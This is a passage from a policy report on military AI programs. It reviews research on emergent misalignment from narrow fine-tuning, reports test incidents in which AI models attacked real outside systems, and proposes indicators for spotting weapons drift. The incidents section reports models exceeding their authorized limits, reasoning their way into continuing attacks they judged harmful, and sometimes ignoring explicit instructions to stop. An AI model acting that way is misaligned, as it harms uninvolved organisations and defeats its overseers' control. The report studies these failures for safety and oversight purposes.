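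Moonshot gave up a modest amount of performance, but this left its model behind a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. A company that also sells coding tools can accept that, but it would probably be unacceptable for a project whose purpose was to beat a rival at hacking.

The project might not have to choose between offensive capability and safety training. In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, but that further training might undo it. If the same is true of hacking, a state could build a safer general model for civilians and train a restricted copy for cyberattacks. It would then have to keep the copy secure and test it separately.

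### Can narrow training make a model broadly worse?

In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

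*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model's original rates of misaligned answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The 6% rate is a better guide to how widely the problem spread.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself. A military project could similarly present its training examples as lawful operations against legitimate targets.

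In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also caused it. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not.

The researchers repeated the work on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. These are the closest public equivalent of a military model without refusals. Before being trained on examples of bad advice, the helpful-only GPT-4o gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but wasn't broadly malicious, so a model can lack refusals without being hostile to people in general. After that training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

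The results were worse with reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded bad answers, helpful-only versions of OpenAI's o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than versions with safety training. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's starting behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A project building AI agents for long cyber operations would probably depend heavily on reinforcement learning, so this result deserves more weight than the fine-tuning result. In another experiment, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they didn't become broadly misaligned.

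### Why might it spread?

The leading explanation is that the training changes the kind of character the model plays. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four downloadable models and traces them to web texts about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, the effect of training a model on military examples would depend largely on whether they resemble the conduct of a disciplined officer or a villain.

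Nadaf tested a possible fix on a smaller model by blocking a set of these internal patterns throughout training. This cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior the training was meant to teach. A military project that faced the same trade-off would have to give up the skill it wanted in order to prevent the broader misalignment.

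It is uncertain how far these results apply to military training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes but that its cause is still disputed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions produced far worse answers than others. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written texts caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. That finding is reassuring about training on military manuals, but less so about training on attacks generated by another AI.

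Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly quick recoveries in its own experiments, but they depended largely on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again. A project shouldn't assume that a little good training at the end will repair any earlier damage.

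### Does it help to call the attack legitimate?

The security-course control suggests that presenting insecure code as educational protects against misalignment, but Nadaf found no such protection in the final answers of a model with 14 billion parameters. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The framing did make a measurable difference to the first step of training. This was one fairly small model with low rates, so the result doesn't overturn the GPT-4o experiment, but a project would have to test the framing on its own model.

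In a related technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that someone has asked for the bad behavior, so the model has less reason to treat it as normal. Anthropic cites work by Tan and colleagues showing that the technique can prevent emergent misalignment. It also found that effective prompts can be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

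Even if the framing works, it replaces a simple rule, refusing all attacks regardless of target, with a harder one, attacking only with permission. The model then has to determine correctly whether it has permission, and in 2026 several models got this wrong.

### Models that attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Researchers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. The company later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe.

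The British institute found a separate incident in July, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people unconnected to the test. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access for this test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

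Anthropic blamed its own incidents on biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and on recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company at first accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but after a fuller investigation it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements.

The British researchers found something similar when they replayed their incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that its target was a real person outside the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction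 not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where the models said an attack would hurt real people. They suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't have the training details to check. If they are right, a military buyer could interview a model about the laws of war, get excellent answers, and learn little about what it would do on an operation.

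Better training may help. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning but reduced it by adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. But newer models aren't always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

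This evidence shows that attack tasks can bring out faults that ordinary use might not. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a military hacking unit would routinely give it such instructions, and might remove the same safeguards that Anthropic removed for its tests. The evidence doesn't establish that training for attack made the models unsafe, because nobody compared them with otherwise identical models without that training.

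A model might behave better with real military orders than it did in a badly specified test, because a military operation normally has a defined target and rules about the use of force. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems the model could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it wrongly assumed was part of its exercise, but it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization.

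### More versions and less time

A project with separate models for intelligence, cyber operations, weapons design, planning and civilian use would have to test all five. Results from one version might not apply to another, because even a small amount of further training can change a model's behavior.

An illustrative calculation shows the cost. Suppose a version has a fault that appears in one of every 1,000 tasks, and testers would recognize it if they saw it. Their chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is:

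1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 3,000 tests, the chance of finding the fault is about 95%. If the testers divide those tests among five versions, each gets 600, and the chance for any one version falls to about 45%. If a deadline then halves the testing, it falls to about 26%. Extra testers and computers could make up the difference, but the tests can be long. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

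The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better than earlier Claude models, perhaps partly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test. More tests of the same kind wouldn't show whether it behaves as well in use.

The Department of Defense has already given itself less time and fewer people to test models, though it can still test them thoroughly. Hegseth set a 30-day target for new commercial models, and in May 2025 he ordered the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing cut by about half.

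Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project's technical teams to report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rises by a set amount. OpenAI's safety framework set that amount at a doubling, and Anthropic's at a fourfold increase. A project that increased its effective compute sixteenfold would trigger four reports under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's, however quickly it grew. She also wants developers to show that a model is safe before they start the next stage, which would protect testing only if the project's leaders were willing to miss a deadline.

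### The case that armed forces want safe models

One argument is that military demand would increase spending on obedience and control, two of the three aims of safety training, because commanders have strong reasons to want reliable AI. Errors are more dangerous in military use than in commercial use, since a weapon that carries out an order incorrectly can kill people on its own side or start a war. Department of Defense policy requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and designs that minimize the chance of unintended attacks.

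This argument is persuasive for failures that commanders can see, but weaker for recklessness, which may look like success. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models kept working on their assigned task and showed no sign of separate goals. An officer who counted completed missions might prefer such a model until it attacked the wrong target. Reliability also protects the operator more than anyone else, since a perfectly obedient system would carry out unlawful orders too.

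Human armies are a reason for optimism. They teach people to use force and deceive enemies, but training, law and rank keep most soldiers from treating their families or officers that way. However, soldiers arrive with a conscience and a fear of punishment, and armies still have to prosecute war crimes after centuries of learning how to maintain discipline. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model can also respond to context, but less dependably than soldiers do.

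Security agencies also have useful procedures for urgent warnings, and most startups have nothing comparable. Since 1959, American officials have had a system called CRITIC for sending such warnings to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, and she suggests a similar system for warning about dangerous AI capabilities.

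Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives a project time for safety work would also address the worry about deadlines, if the project had a plan for using that time. Barnett and Scher treat it as an open research question what safety plan would let a national project either build a controllable AI or notice in time that it couldn't. Without such a plan, the project could just as easily use the extra months to develop its next weapon.

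### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful experiment would compare three copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on simulated attacks with clear authorization and limits, the second on the same attacks without them, and the third on equally difficult tasks that don't involve attacks. They would then give each copy long assignments in fields unrelated to its training and test whether it stayed within its instructions, told its operators the truth and stopped when ordered.

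If the first copy did as well as the third, the conflict would be mostly about refusals, and a careful military project could manage it. If it did worse despite its clear limits, training for attack would be damaging the obedience commanders want. A difference between the first two copies would show how much the limits helped. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on large models and with reinforcement learning, because both seem to affect the results.

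Comparing government models with their civilian versions would provide more direct evidence. A company could have an independent evaluator test both on the same long tasks, then publish the difference in how often they exceeded their instructions. Secrecy makes this harder but not impossible. Anthropic agreed to let the evaluator METR examine records of its incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A government could make a similar arrangement with outside testers who have security clearances.

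## How could outsiders tell that a state AI program is drifting toward weapons?

Nobody appears to have tested a method for detecting weapons drift from outside a program. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls for studies that follow research over many years and record when it turns into weapons. Similarly, MINT Research found no paper in its literature review that specified what to measure to check for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors for a national AGI project, and a channel through which a surrogate would argue an anonymous employee's objection. But these would help insiders, and she designed them to catch safety problems rather than a change of purpose.

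Outsiders have to rely on indicators drawn from documented cases and from research on dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Nobody has measured how often these indicators give false alarms or miss real changes.

### A change of purpose in public view

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI center, is a useful case because much of the pressure on it was public. The institute opened in 2015 and worked on subjects such as health and environmental sustainability. In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute, telling it to focus on defense and national security. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that employees alleged he had threatened its funding. The institute agreed in August to "step up" its defense work, and its chief executive announced her departure in September.

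The Alan Turing Institute's civilian work continued. Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, reported that the new program kept health and the environment alongside defense, though the institute also appointed a former Royal Air Force officer to lead a review meant to increase its focus on defense. A year later, a job advertisement in the institute's *Vacancy Search Results* still listed the environment, sustainability and fundamental research among its missions. UKRI, the institute's public funder, had a narrower emphasis, and its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* gave the aim as serving Britain's AI needs in "national resilience, security and defence".

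Kyle's letter was the earliest and clearest sign of the change. The departures are harder to interpret. UnHerd (2025) attributed staff complaints to project cuts during a funding crisis, and noted that researchers had already criticized the institute for having little impact. The public record doesn't show how much money or computing power moved to defense, so it is unclear how far the institute drifted.

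Sahoo and colleagues identify decisions that can turn research military, such as accepting defense money, licensing results and forming partnerships with defense companies. They want institutions to have binding power to refuse at these points. These decisions often leave public records, so outsiders without that power can use them as signs of drift.

### Ten indicators

| Indicator | What to observe | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
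|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays and sets requirements | A defense or intelligence agency takes over the funding or writes the goals | Budgets, grant calls, ministers' letters | A civilian funder can pass on military goals |
| Computing power and budget by use | More goes to targeting, hacking or weapons design | Budgets and award lists; agencies rarely publish computing shares | The military share also rises when managers cut civilian work |
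| Budget category | Money moves from research to prototypes and weapons development | Defense budget documents | "Basic research" can have battlefield aims |
| Share of work classified | Projects disappear from public lists | Award lists, jobs that require clearances | Officials may classify harmless work out of habit |
| First users | Soldiers or analysts get the system before civilians | Announcements, contracts | Security agencies may simply be ready sooner |
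| What internal tests reward | Managers score speed, targets found or successful attacks | Audits, published memos | Developers also test attack skills for safety reasons |
| Military versions of models | A developer makes a version with fewer refusals | Company announcements | The military may use the ordinary version |
| Waivers of safety rules | Officials grant more exceptions | Notices to Congress, agency websites | There may be no waivers because no rule applies |
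| Contract terms | Limits on military use disappear | Court filings, purchasing notices | A contract can permit uses that nobody has tried |
| Departures of civilian researchers | Scientists resign or stop publishing | News reports, publication records | People also leave over pay or bad management |

Anyone who checks all ten indicators will usually find something. If each had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the chance of three or more would be only about 7%. In practice the indicators aren't independent. Moving a project to a secret site would change its award lists, job advertisements and publications at once, so signs with the same cause should count as one.

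The defense share of a program's budget can rise even when defense spending doesn't, so outsiders need to track the amounts as well. A program that spends 20 units on defense and 80 on civilian work has a defense share of 20%. If it loses half its civilian funding and nothing else changes, the share rises to 33%.

### What the United States makes public

Budget documents are the best public source on who pays for a program, and they can also show how close it is to use. The Department of Defense divides its research and development money into eight categories, starting with basic research and applied research. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, one recent request included more than $20 billion for science and technology and more than $40 billion for advanced components and prototypes. A project that moves from the first group to the second is getting closer to use.

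The "basic research" label is less informative. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman 2024) draws on 7,187 documents from the department's grant calls between 2007 and 2023. One call offered basic research funding for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", and an Army call listed aiming artillery as a possible use of laser sensing. Other researchers could repeat this work, because the calls are on a public government website. But Widder and colleagues closely read selected examples and did not count how common such language was. Grant calls also show what officials wanted, which may differ from what the scientists did with the money.

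Even the Department of Defense's central research office estimates that it knows about only 70% to 80% of what the armed services are developing in fields such as AI, according to GAO findings reported by The Washington Times (2026).

Civilian agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Government Executive (2026) reported that the 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, and lets other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. The Department of Defense has its own inventory, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that it omitted classified work. Officials said they would address this in later phases.

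The Department of Defense's public reports on AI waivers will reveal little about weapons, because they cover waivers of the government's minimum risk practices for AI, which don't apply to national security systems. By April 3, 2026, every agency outside the intelligence community, including the Department, had to publish a summary of each case in which it had waived those practices.

Autonomous weapons have stricter reporting rules. Under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on them, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three things that the law requires the department to tell Congress:

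- any change to the directive, within 30 days
- which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, in a yearly report until the end of 2029
- any waiver issued under the directive

When the yearly reporting requirement was still in a bill, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the report would also have to list weapons under review and weapons that failed to get approval. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a summary of the enacted law, confirms that the department can include a classified annex. All three reporting duties are to Congress, so the public depends on what lawmakers or the department choose to release.

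The directive also excludes cyber tools and anything that isn't a weapon system. This exempts an AI agent that breaks into power grids, and probably software that only recommends targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, so the number reported could change with the definition.

Congress may widen these rules. A bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) has a broader category, "high-consequence" AI, that includes cyber operations and intelligence support for lethal targeting. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on a separate committee vote, but neither a bill nor a committee vote creates a legal duty.

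Audits are less frequent, but they can show what happens inside a project. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to generalize from. Another GAO audit found that the department's independent testing office had only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programs on its oversight list in February, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), so outsiders who rely on that office's findings will miss most of these programs.

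Contract terms are harder to follow. GAO found that agencies sometimes obtain advanced AI through agreements outside the federal purchasing rules, according to HSToday's *GAO*, so a search of ordinary contracts may miss these agreements. The limits in Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense became widely known in February 2026, when both sides discussed their dispute in public. A change of terms that neither side discussed publicly could go unnoticed.

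### Two programs compared

The seven projects in Hegseth's January 2026 memo are military, and the Genesis Mission is mixed. Here is how the indicators apply to them:

| Indicator | January memo | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays and sets requirements | Military | Mixed, under a department that funds both science and nuclear weapons |
| Computing power and budget by use | Unknown | Mostly unknown, though the announced awards are largely civilian |
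| Budget category | Unknown, but six-month deadlines suggest early use | Mostly research, judging by the announced awards |
| Share of work classified | Unknown, with some related initiatives in a secret annex | Unknown |
| First users | Military | Mixed |
| What internal tests reward | Speed of deployment | Mixed scientific and security goals |
| Military versions of models | Unclear, since it asks for commercial models without usage limits | Unknown |
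| Waivers of safety rules | A board can waive internal requirements | Unknown |
| Contract terms | Any lawful military use | Unknown |
| Departures of civilian researchers | Unknown | Unknown |

The payer, the users and the contract terms make it clear that the January memo is about military use, even with several unknowns. The department is open about this. In a press release reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), its Super Intelligence Office described its job as "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale".

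The memo's projects were military from the day Hegseth ordered them, so someone who looked only for change would find nothing to report. The same would be true of a national AGI project founded for military superiority. Outsiders should therefore record how military a program is when it starts, using its founding order, first budget and first contracts, and repeat the same measurements every year.

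If a civilian program drifts toward weapons, critics can hold officials to its original purpose, but if the program was military from the start, officials have broken no promise and critics have to argue against the purpose itself.

The table can't yet show whether the Genesis Mission is drifting toward weapons. Weapons design and production account for about 9% of its published challenges, which is a reasonable starting point, but the list doesn't show how the mission spends its money. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* refers readers to the mission's website, and may leave out much of the mission's work because OMB exempts research and national security systems. The department's budget should be more useful, because it separates money for nuclear weapons from money for science. A steady shift in the mission's spending from the science accounts to the weapons account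 would be strong evidence of drift.

### False alarms

Defensive cyber work is likely to cause many false alarms. A team that looks for flaws in software will run tests that reward successful attacks, hire people with security clearances and keep its results secret for a time. Outsiders can check whether the team later reports the flaws to the software's makers and whether repairs follow, which would suggest that the work is probably defensive. If few repairs appear, the team may be saving the flaws for attacks, or it may be protecting classified systems.

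Shared infrastructure also causes false alarms. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that armed forces increasingly rely on the same cloud services, AI models and researchers as civilians. A defense contract with a cloud company therefore doesn't show that the company's other customers are doing military work. The paper suggests that research institutions set clear boundaries and consider review boards like those for biosafety and human experiments. If the institutions published the boards' records, outsiders could check them.

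A military label can also mislead outsiders. The Mansfield Amendment gave researchers a reason to describe civilian science as useful to the armed forces, and a project competing for defense money today has the same incentive. Secrecy can mislead them too, because some of it is bureaucratic habit. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a Department of Defense memo that attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures.

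### Missed cases

Secret spending limits what any public count can show. Let p be the weapons share of a program's public spending and s the share of its total spending that is secret. The true weapons share is then somewhere between:

p(1 − s) and p(1 − s) + s

If 40% of a program's spending is secret and weapons make up 10% of the public part, the true share of total spending that goes to weapons could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The program could move most of its secret money into weapons without changing the public figure.

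The table would also miss a general model that someone repurposes after delivery. The laboratory's budget, staff and tests could look civilian while an intelligence agency used the finished model to choose targets. Claude's reported use in the Maven targeting system came close to this. The evidence in such cases is in the buyer's contracts and in what other companies build around the model, so outsiders have to watch the buyer as well as the developer.

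How an institution defines weapons research can hide weapons work. Widder and colleagues describe how Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not attached any weapons to it. The label was accurate for the university's part of the work but gave little indication of the vehicle's purpose.

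A sudden drop in published research can be a sign of weapons work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on an atomic bomb. This sign would be less useful for AI, because the leading companies already keep much of their best research secret for commercial reasons.
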